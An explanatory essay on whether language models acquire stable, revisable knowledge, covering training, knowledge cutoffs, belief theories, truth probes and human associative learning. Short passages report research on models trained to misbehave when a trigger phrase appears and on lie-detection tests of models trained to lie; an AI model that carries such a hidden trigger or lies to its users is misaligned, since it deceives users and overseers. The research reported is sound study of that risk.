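# Learning from experience and learning by next-token prediction: whether language models acquire stable, revisable knowledge

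## How language models are trained and where their facts are held

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude can state a huge number of facts, most of which they learned by being trained to predict existing text. People instead learn facts by looking, acting, listening to others and being corrected, and this difference matters most when a fact changes.

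In an invented example, Ruth Okafor retires in March after eleven years as director of the Alder Museum, and the trustees appoint Daniel Lindqvist. A registrar at the museum hears the news at a staff meeting. In April she says "Ruth" once by mistake, and a colleague corrects her. From then on she sends the loan forms to Lindqvist and expects him at openings, and a new contract with Okafor's signature on it would puzzle her. She can still say who ran the museum two years ago. A language model whose training ended in January was trained on hundreds of pages that name Okafor as director and none that name Lindqvist. To update it, someone has to add the new name and stop the model from giving the old one in answer to questions about the present. How anyone could do that depends on how the model learned the old name.

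Thousands of facts can change at once. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321 (Phan and Nguyen, 2026, *ViAdminShift*). Every postal address in the country lost its district, but the weights of language models already in use stayed the same.

### One step of training

A program called a tokenizer first splits text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer name may be split into pieces, such as "Oka" and "for". Every token belongs to a fixed vocabulary, typically of many thousands of entries. The model is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on numbers called weights, which start out random and are adjusted during training.

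Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good worked example because the institute publishes the training text, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 7 billion weights and another with 32 billion.

Given a stretch of tokens, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary and converts the scores into a probability distribution, a set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With $\theta$ for the weights and $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ for the tokens so far, the probability of the next token is

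$$P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

To write something, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Training runs the same computation on text that somebody has already written. Suppose a document reads "The director of the Alder Museum is Ruth Okafor", and the model has processed everything up to "Ruth". Early in training it might assign "Oka" a probability of 0.001. The training program looks up the token that actually follows and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the prediction went:

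$$L(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. Calculus then yields the gradient, which records for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The program nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

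where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the nudge. (Working systems use refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same.) After the step, "Oka" is a little more probable in that place. Nobody has told the model that the sentence is true, or that it states a fact at all; what else the loss rewards is a question of its own.

The program averages the loss over a batch of text before each adjustment to the weights. Ettinger and colleagues used batches of 4 million tokens for the smaller Olmo 3 model and 8 million for the larger. Pretraining the smaller model on 5.93 trillion tokens took well over a million adjustments, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0003 and fell to a tenth of that by the end. A sentence about the museum therefore shares its adjustment with millions of tokens about other things, and the weights it changes are also used for those other things. The network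 has no labelled entry for the museum's director that a trainer could look up and overwrite, though researchers have tried to find where in the network such a fact is stored.

### From pretraining to an assistant

Pretraining repeats this step over a vast body of text. For Olmo 3, most of that text was web pages, academic PDFs and code. The model then trained on another 100 billion tokens, chosen for quality and heavy in mathematics, programming and question answering. Finally, it trained on 50 or 100 billion more, including many long documents, so that it could handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens.

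Companies that sell models publish much less. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Anthropic gives only a range for the amount of text used to train its model Claude Opus 5, more than 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic says the sources include web crawls, licensed and private collections, physical texts, chats that users have allowed it to use, and synthetic text from other models.

A pretrained model continues text but is not yet an assistant. Given the question "Who directs the Alder Museum?", it might continue with an answer or with four more questions, as on a quiz sheet. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In its reports on the current Claude models, Anthropic (2026) describes pretraining on large and diverse data, followed by "substantial post-training" to make an effective assistant.

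Developers usually start post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on prompts paired with good responses. The loss is still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, but the text is different. Developers then train the model on preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimization is a shorter method that drops the second model and trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers. A model can also judge the pairs. The preference data for Olmo 3 included pairs judged by a GPT model, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

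In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model produces a whole answer, a program checks it (a sum against the known result, or code against a set of tests), and training makes the kinds of answer that pass more probable, without giving the model a text to imitate. This is the part of the pipeline closest to learning from the consequences of one's own actions.

The training stages differ greatly in size. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 assistant was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens of text, while its post-training used roughly 2.2 million examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. For the larger model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of pretraining, including its two follow-on stages, and about 9 days of post-training, including time spent trying out settings. Given these proportions, a model will nearly always have learned a minor fact,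 such as the name of a museum director, during pretraining. Post-training probably has more influence on whether the model states the name flatly, hedges or declines to answer.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Post-training consists largely of fine-tuning. A researcher who trains a finished model on a few hundred documents about Daniel Lindqvist is also fine-tuning it.

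### Fixed weights and the knowledge cutoff

A model's weights normally stay the same after release. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the weights behind an existing model name and gives an updated model a new name; only the surrounding software, such as safety filters, may change. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the vast majority of providers work this way.

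One exception is Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. It retrains the model behind its code suggestions on what users accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day, an approach it calls unusual. Cursor also trains its coding agent on live feedback, which it reports arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. This feedback shows whether a piece of code was useful, which is different from learning a new fact, such as news about a museum.

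So telling an ordinary deployed model that Lindqvist has taken over does not change its weights. If the user has agreed, the conversation may be used to train a later model.

Developers therefore publish a knowledge cutoff, the date up to which a model's training text is supposed to reach. This date is less exact than it sounds. Anthropic's *Models overview* has listed two dates for each model: a "training data cutoff", and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the same or earlier, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For one Claude model these were January 2026 and August 2025. For Claude Opus 5, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, while Anthropic's training summary mentions data collected as late as July. Paleka and colleagues point out that such gaps can arise when a stated cutoff covers only the pretraining text, because later preference data can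 add a little newer information.

Old text is another cause. *Dated Data* (2024) traces part of the gap between stated and effective cutoffs to fresh web crawls that contain a lot of older material, and to duplicates that developers fail to remove. In the museum example, a crawl made in June would include Lindqvist's name on the staff page and perhaps in two news items, but Okafor's name in eleven years of press releases and catalogues, and in every copy of them. Even if a model's cutoff is well after the appointment, its training data may contain the old name a hundred times as often as the new one.

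A model can misstate its own training cutoff, because it generates that answer like any other. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports a company-declared cutoff of July 2024, a measured cutoff of September 2023, and the model's own answer of September 2021. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year, and it gave no date. When they added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They allow that this may have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit.

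### Weights and context

A model can draw a fact from its weights or from its context, which *Beyond the Parameters* (2026) defines as the sequence of tokens visible to the model while it generates. The context includes the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation, any pasted documents, and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the service. If the user pastes the trustees' announcement above the question, the model can answer "Lindqvist" without any change to its weights.

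The model converts the tokens of the context into intermediate numbers, called activations, and stores some of them while it computes the distribution for each new token. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this activation memory and distinguishes it from the parametric memory in the weights. Augenstein (2026) makes the same distinction in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. In a new conversation without the announcement, the model has only its weights to draw on, so it answers Okafor again.

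Companies use the context to supply facts that are too recent for the model's weights. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service, for a model with a cutoff of November 2024, contained a sentence naming Donald Trump as president and giving the date of his inauguration in January 2025. Adding such a sentence takes effect at once and needs no training, but the sentence has to appear at the start of every conversation. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains that a service must supply text in the prompt again for each query, whereas writing the same knowledge into the weights takes a separate training run, and another whenever the knowledge changes. The context also has limited room. Claude Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens of input, less than a ten-millionth of the text in its training.

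In most systems, web search and the "memory" features of chat products work by adding text to the context, so they are not a separate source of facts. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in document search, the software has to insert the retrieved text into the prompt before the model can use it.

It can be hard to tell whether an answer came from the context or the model's weights. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) uses a rule based only on behaviour, counting whatever the context entails as contextual knowledge and anything else in the answer as parametric. The rule is practical, but it cannot separate the two sources where they agree. If the pasted page and the weights both give Okafor, the answer "Okafor" counts as contextual whichever source produced it. The answer reveals little about its source unless the two conflict, as they do when a fact has recently changed.

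### Writing a fact down

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. The museum's old and new facts are

$$(\text{Alder Museum},\ \text{director},\ \text{Ruth Okafor}) \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{Alder Museum},\ \text{director},\ \text{Daniel Lindqvist}).$$

The subject and the relation stay put while the object changes from $o$ to $o^*$.

The triple also gives a recipe for a test. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) turned triples into sentences with a blank for the object and had models fill it in. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) sets out the procedure: choose a sentence template for the relation, insert the subject, let the model score every token in its vocabulary, and count the fact as known if the right object is among the $k$ highest. Models that write from left to right need the blank at the end. For these, *WikiFactDiff*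 (2024), a dataset of changed facts, gets two uses out of one template. "The director of the Alder Museum is Daniel Lindqvist" is the sentence from which a model is to learn the change, and the same words without the name are the test. Success would mean at least that

$$P_\theta(o^* \mid s, r) > P_\theta(o \mid s, r),$$

where the probability of a name of several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

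The notation leaves out dates, so the triple naming Okafor was true in February and false in April. It also leaves out the reasons anyone had to accept the triple. Most importantly, a model's high probability for a name at the end of one sentence is weak evidence that it knows who runs the museum in the way the registrar does.

One question is whether the model has a belief about the director, meaning a state that represents Okafor as holding the post and guides what the model states, infers and does, rather than a habit of finishing one sentence in one way. A second is whether that state is stable. It should stay the same when a user merely insists on a different name, when the model reads a page of irrelevant text, or when it is trained further on something unrelated. A third is whether the state is revisable. Given the trustees' announcement, the model should replace Okafor with Lindqvist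 as the current director, update its answer about who approves loans, and still represent Okafor as the director for the years she held the post.

These questions can have different answers. A model that switches to Lindqvist after reading the announcement may switch just as readily to any name a user types, while a model that keeps answering Okafor despite every false claim may also keep doing so after reading the announcement. An experimenter could establish how stable a model's answers are, and how well they respond to evidence, without showing that the model holds a belief.

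## What it takes for a system to have a belief

The registrar at the Alder Museum believes that Daniel Lindqvist is its director. Her belief is a state that represents him as holding the post and guides what she says, infers and does. Beliefs come in degrees. If she had heard only a rumour of the appointment, she might have thought it 70% likely, and philosophers would call that 0.7 her credence. For her belief to count as knowledge, it must be true, and on most accounts she must also have good grounds for it, so a lucky guess would not count. Machine-learning papers often use "knowledge" for much less, such as success on a fill-in-the-blank test.

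With people, an experimenter can find out a credence by paying for it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a payment rule based on the Brier score. A person who announces a credence of $x$ in a claim receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim turns out true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it turns out false. If her real credence is $p$, she expects to receive

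$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-x^2].$$

The derivative with respect to $x$ is $2(p-x)$, so her expected payment is highest when she reports what she really thinks, $x=p$. A language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about the money.

It is also unclear which of a model's outputs represents its credence. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that models can express confidence in two ways. A model could give a probability of 0.8 to the name "Ruth Okafor", or a probability of 1 to the words "Ruth Okafor, I am 80% sure of it". Post-training pushes models towards putting their doubts into words, or towards expressing none. Nobody has an independent measure of what a model knows to check either number against.

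### Saying, storing and playing a part

People say many things they do not believe. In *Assertion and Belief* (2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues contrast a speaker who asserts that it is raining, and so vouches for her own belief, with a pupil who reads the same sentence from a worksheet without vouching for it. When a model outputs "The director is Ruth Okafor", the words alone do not show whether it is more like the speaker or the pupil. Asking the model does not settle the question either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model questioned about its beliefs probably does not inspect its internal state, since it only has to produce an answer that fits its training.

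A system can store information without believing it. The museum's old catalogue contains Okafor's name but has no belief about who runs the museum. Murray Shanahan, whom Levinstein and Herrmann quote, makes the same point about Wikipedia. Saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda would be a figure of speech.

A model can also play a part. If a user asks it to answer as a medieval astronomer, it may write that the sun circles the earth, and nobody would take this as its belief. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss a harder case, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Such a model might be deceiving strategically, which would require it to represent one thing as true and say another, or it might have something closer to a conditioned reflex. Smith and Chughtai suggest that for current models there may be no fact about which description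 is correct.

### Belief as a pattern that predicts behaviour

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, if we know that a registrar believes Lindqvist is director and that she wants her forms approved, we can predict that she will send them to Lindqvist without knowing anything about her neurons. Dennett accepted that even a thermostat has beliefs in a minimal sense, and he saw no sharp line between thermostats and people.

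Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account is more demanding. He holds that believing something means matching a stereotype made up of many dispositions: to say it, draw conclusions from it, act on it and feel surprise if it proves false. A person can match part of the stereotype, as the registrar did in April when she still said "Ruth" by mistake. A language model may be disposed to state a claim and draw conclusions from it, while the feeling of surprise is absent or impossible to check. In that case, the account gives no plain yes or no answer to whether the model believes the claim.

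Dennett's version is well suited to experiment, and Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran one in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings. In one, the model read a patient's details and judged whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In another, it read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf. In the last, it forecast the results of social science experiments. For every case, the model answered 16 separate prompts, three about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision, such as whether to vote a player out.

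Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number per case, $z$, which stands for the model's credence. For each yes-or-no decision they fitted

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid z)}{1-P(\text{yes}\mid z)} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta > 0,$$

so that a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. The restriction matters, because with a flexible enough formula one number could encode any behaviour at all. On new cases they estimated $z$ from the likelihood answers and predicted the decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Weaker models did much worse. A second hidden number per case brought no detectable improvement.

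The experiment also worded the same decision in different ways. Some prompts told the model to act if the probability exceeded one third. Others said that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or described acting as a bet that won two points if the event occurred and lost one if it did not. Anyone maximising expected value would make the same choice under all three wordings. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to act when the decision was worded as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest model.

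For strong models, then, attributing beliefs does help predict behaviour, as Dennett asked. But the credences in this experiment are mostly judgements that a model reaches from a case description in its context, whereas the museum director's name has to come from the weights. The credences also depend partly on the individual run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a case was associated with which piece of reasoning came before them. They tested only one-off decisions, and they concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

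### Looking inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein think behaviour is poor evidence of whether a language model has beliefs. A model's behaviour consists almost entirely of text, and anything in the prompt may affect it. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, and nobody can do the equivalent with a human brain. They would therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a pattern in the activations that marks a statement as true or false and that the model uses to generate text.

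Researchers usually look for beliefs in a language model with a truth probe. A researcher collects statements, about half of them true, such as the true "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and the false "Rome is the name of a country". She runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the activations at an early word cannot reflect the rest of the sentence. She then trains a small, separate classifier to tell true statements from false ones using only the recorded activations.

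In the simplest version, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call a mass-mean probe, she averages the activations of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and of the false ones, $\mu^-$, and takes the difference $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. This gives a direction from false to true. A new statement whose centred activations are $h$ then gets the score

$$p(h) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} h),$$

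where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

A working probe shows that a classifier can recover the labels from the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for counting the pattern it finds as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A pattern can meet each of these to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the pattern gives the right answer on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on this basis, testing each on a topic absent from its training. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and got 81 to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. When they tested negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Adding the original facts and a set of negated sentences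 about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences. A probe that detects whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together but ignores the "not" would be expected to score below chance on the negated sentences.

Coherence means that the pattern respects logic and survives rewording, so that a high score for "Paris is in France" goes with a low one for "Paris is not in France". Collin Burns and colleagues had built a probe on coherence alone, with no true or false labels. Given a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, training minimises

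$$\bigl(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\bigr)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term pushes the two scores to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the probe on simple facts and their negations, it met both conditions almost perfectly but was right only 50 to 57% of the time. At the last layer, it gave plain sentences an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had learned to detect negation. A probe that tracks whether most people believe a sentence could also meet both conditions, so coherence alone cannot identify beliefs.

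Uniformity means that the same pattern marks truth across subjects. Marks and Tegmark looked for such a pattern in Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. In the version with 13 billion weights, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" along the opposite direction. In the version with 70 billion weights, both kinds separated along the same direction. Probes trained only on these number comparisons classified statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy in both models. Training on statements together with their opposites made probes generalise better, including to negated sentences on other topics, so the early probes' failure with "not" came at least partly from their training data.

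Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were only detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives France the highest probability of any country, which would make the sentence false. Across negated city sentences, the correlation between probability and truth was −0.63. Probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance on such data, but the truth probes did not.

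Use means that the model relies on the pattern. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone asks a model what to take out in the rain. If a researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test, shifting a model's activations along a probe's direction while it labelled statements about Spanish words TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as false ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, a mass-mean probe trained on city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. A probe trained by logistic regression classified the statements about as well but scored only 0.33 and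 0.52.

This is the best evidence among these experiments that a model uses a representation of truth, but it has gaps. A direction derived from likely and unlikely text that contained no truths still scored 0.70 and 0.54, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why. Labelling a sentence TRUE is also a much narrower use of a belief than choosing an umbrella. Because the statements were simple and uncontroversial, the experiments could not separate "true" from "commonly believed". In the museum example, the two differ as soon as Okafor retires, because most web pages still name her.

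Reading a model's beliefs from its activations has not yet replaced questioning the model. In 2025 Anthropic tested ways of catching models in lies, including lies it had trained them to tell. Asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.88, and it also relied on asking, but used a model with extra training in honesty. Other researchers have applied truth probes to false facts that they trained into a model.

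The four standards apply to a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether its beliefs must also cohere over time, and they are especially reluctant to require this while training is changing the weights. A pattern could therefore meet all four standards and still not change when the museum gets a new director.

### One believer, many or none

Even a well-behaved representation might not be the model's own view. Pretraining text comes from many authors who disagree, and predicting what comes next often depends on who is writing. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models therefore represent the beliefs and aims of whoever seems to be producing the text. In his words, which Hase and colleagues quote, "beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". On this view, a model may continue an old press release with Okafor's name and a new staff page with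 Lindqvist's without contradicting itself, because it is simulating two writers with different beliefs. Training the model on a single sentence about Lindqvist may then change what one of those writers appears to believe without affecting the others.

Hase and colleagues contrast this with post-training, which rewards a model for giving true and consistent answers regardless of who is asking. Some philosophers think that is enough to give a model beliefs of its own. Hase and colleagues admit that they don't know how far post-training moves models in that direction.

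A more deflationary view treats the model as a database. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, with its fill-in-the-blank test, encouraged this way of talking. A database has no aim of holding only true or consistent records, and if two records conflict, whoever maintains it is at fault. If models are like this, there is little reason to expect one to adjust its other answers after a change, and developers would have to make every correction themselves. Hase and colleagues again reply that post-training gives a model a goal beyond storage. The database view also fits poorly with Smolin and Wilder's results, because looking up stored records would not explain why a model's decisions about a particular patient are consistent with each other.

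### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more basic doubt in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes good at predicting how each person replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

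Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they take to be a relation between words and something outside language. If they are right, a model trained on text has no beliefs about the museum's director, because nothing connects its word "director" to a person. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the octopus example as a prediction of what such systems would write. But Bender and Koller could still deny that the advice means anything to the system.

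Shanahan similarly argues from the training task that a model which only predicts sequences of words cannot be sensitive to whether they are true. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people still track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how the same could happen with text. They trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false near false. In such data, telling whether the text so far is true helps to predict what follows. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and much later came to separate true from false statements in its activations,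 which lowered its loss further. Experiments on pretrained models supported the same account. The mechanism needs text in which truths and falsehoods cluster separately, so prediction can reward tracking the truth but is not guaranteed to.

None of this shows that the model's words refer to anything. Herrmann and Levinstein mention two replies to this concern. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a word can refer through its history in a community of speakers. People can talk about Socrates without having met him, and the words of a model trained on their writing may refer to him too. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill locate meaning mainly in how concepts relate to one another, which text records in great detail.

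### Moore's paradox

Bender and other colleagues later added that a language model has no model of its reader's state of mind. Zheng and colleagues tested a closely related point, whether models connect what a speaker says with what she believes. They used a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. Asserting it is odd because the speaker vouches for a belief and then denies having it.

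Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models, eleven with openly available weights and Claude Haiku 5.5. They took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and made sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but that's okay" (a harmless sentence) or "but it isn't" (a contradiction). They attributed each sentence to a speaker named Robin and asked the models whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentence most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least often, in the same order as people do. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning on and 40 with it off. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

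The models did less well on further questions. Zheng and colleagues described Robin's situation and asked what she might say. Separately, they gave the models her words and asked what situation she might be in. For example, when Robin had evidence that a glass walkway was safe but believed it was not, most models predicted that she would say it was unsafe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that". But when given that sentence, many of the same models judged that she was likely to be in this situation. With reasoning on, models in the four families accepted between 27 and 58% of the situations in which their own earlier answers had ruled out her saying such a thing. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

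Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and do not derive it from what a speaker must believe. They caution that larger commercial models may differ and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. How much this bears on whether models have beliefs depends on an old dispute over whether a creature needs the concept of belief to have beliefs. Donald Davidson held that it does, and on his view a shaky grasp of the concept counts seriously against a model having beliefs, but anyone who thinks a dog can believe its owner is at the door rejects that requirement.

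## How people form and revise beliefs

A dog that runs to the door at the sound of a key expects its owner, whether or not we call that a belief. It learned to expect this from what followed the sound on earlier evenings. People also learn many things from repeated experience, and psychologists have a formula for this kind of learning. But the registrar at the Alder Museum learned about Daniel Lindqvist by hearing his name once at a staff meeting and believing what she heard.

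### Learning from prediction errors

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn that one event signals another. Write $V$ for the strength of the dog's association between the key and its owner, and $\lambda$ for the strength that the outcome supports, which is 1 if the owner comes in and 0 if he doesn't. After each occasion, the association changes by

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(\lambda - V),$$

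where the learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The difference $\lambda - V$ is the prediction error.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.3$ and the dog starts with no association, so $V = 0$. The first time the owner comes in after the sound, $V$ rises by 0.3 × 1, to 0.30. The second time, the error is 0.70, so $V$ rises by 0.21, to 0.51. After the third arrival, $V$ is about 0.66. After ten, it is 0.97, and further arrivals barely change it. If the owner then moves out and a lodger uses the key, $\lambda$ is 0 and $V$ loses 30% of its value each time.

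To test the rule on animals, a researcher has to connect $V$ with behaviour. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* makes the simplest assumption, that $V$ is the probability that the animal responds to the signal. A bee with a $V$ of 0.51 should then respond about half the time.

The formula has the same form as a step of language-model training. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - V)^2$, its derivative with respect to $V$ is $-(\lambda - V)$, and moving $V$ against the derivative at rate $\alpha$ gives Rescorla and Wagner's rule. Unlike the dog, which learns from errors about who walks through the door, a language model learns from errors in predicting text.

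Much of the rule's influence comes from its predictions about signals that occur together. In these cases, the animal compares the outcome with the sum of the signals' associations. If the key already predicts the owner perfectly, and a bell starts to ring whenever the key turns, no error remains, so the dog learns nothing about the bell. Psychologists call this blocking, and *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* counts it among the rule's successes. A less obvious prediction is that associations can weaken even when the reward always arrives. If an animal has learned two signals separately, each with a $V$ of 1, it expects a total of 2 when they occur together but receives 1. The error is −1, so with $\alpha = 0.3$ each association drops to 0.7. Rescorla found such a drop in experiments, which *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* takes as evidence that only unexpected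 rewards produce learning.

The rule fits the registrar poorly. With a learning rate of 0.3, she would need nine announcements before her association between "director" and "Lindqvist" reached 0.95. With a rate of 0.95, she would need only one, but a single misprint in a newsletter would then almost erase the association. *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain* points out that people can learn slowly in some situations and from one exposure in others, and that a constant rate cannot reproduce this switch.

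The rule also keeps no history, because each new value of $V$ replaces the last. Yet Rescorla himself noticed that after two signals had lost strength by occurring together, rats recovered their response to one of them without further training. *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* concludes that the original association was still there and that the rule needs revising. The registrar has kept her old belief in a more useful form, since she can say that Ruth Okafor was director until March. A single number for the strength of an association could not record that date or the fact that the registrar heard the news from the trustees.

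### A fast store and a slow one

Learning from one exposure is risky for a network that stores many things in the same connections. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* gives the example of a simulated network that has learned a vocabulary by many small adjustments. If a researcher then trains it on one new word alone, the large, quick changes it needs will damage other words that rely on the same connections. People pick up new words without losing old ones, so they can't be learning words only in this way. (Artificial networks in general are prone to this loss, known as catastrophic forgetting.)

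James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed a solution in 1995, the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the brain has two memory stores. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, records single episodes quickly and gives each one a distinct pattern of activity, so that similar episodes interfere less with each other. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which lets it extract what many episodes have in common. The hippocampus later reactivates its recent episodes, particularly during sleep. This replay lets the neocortex learn from them in many small steps, mixed with learning about other things, instead of in one large step.

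On this account, the registrar would at first remember Lindqvist's appointment as part of a particular meeting. Over weeks or months, it would become general knowledge that she could recall without thinking of the meeting.

Some of the evidence comes from patients with damage to the hippocampus. *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation* reports that they have trouble forming new memories and recalling recent ones, and also describes recordings of replay in sleeping rats. Older memories survive better, and *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* explains that this pattern led researchers to see the hippocampus as a temporary store. The division between hippocampus and neocortex is probably less tidy than the theory suggests. People can find patterns across events within minutes, which is too fast for a slow neocortex,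 and *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (2026) argues for a similar division of labour inside the hippocampus itself.

The slow store can also learn quickly. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues published a study of rats that searched for food in an arena. They buried six flavours of food, each in its own sand well, and put a flavoured pellet in the start box to signal which well to dig in. The rats took several weeks to learn the six pairs. The experimenters then added two new flavours in two new wells. *Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales* recounts that the rats learned both new pairs after one trial, and that 48 hours later their memory of them no longer depended on the hippocampus, a change that normally takes weeks. Tse and colleagues attributed the speed to a schema, an organised body of knowledge that the new facts fitted into.

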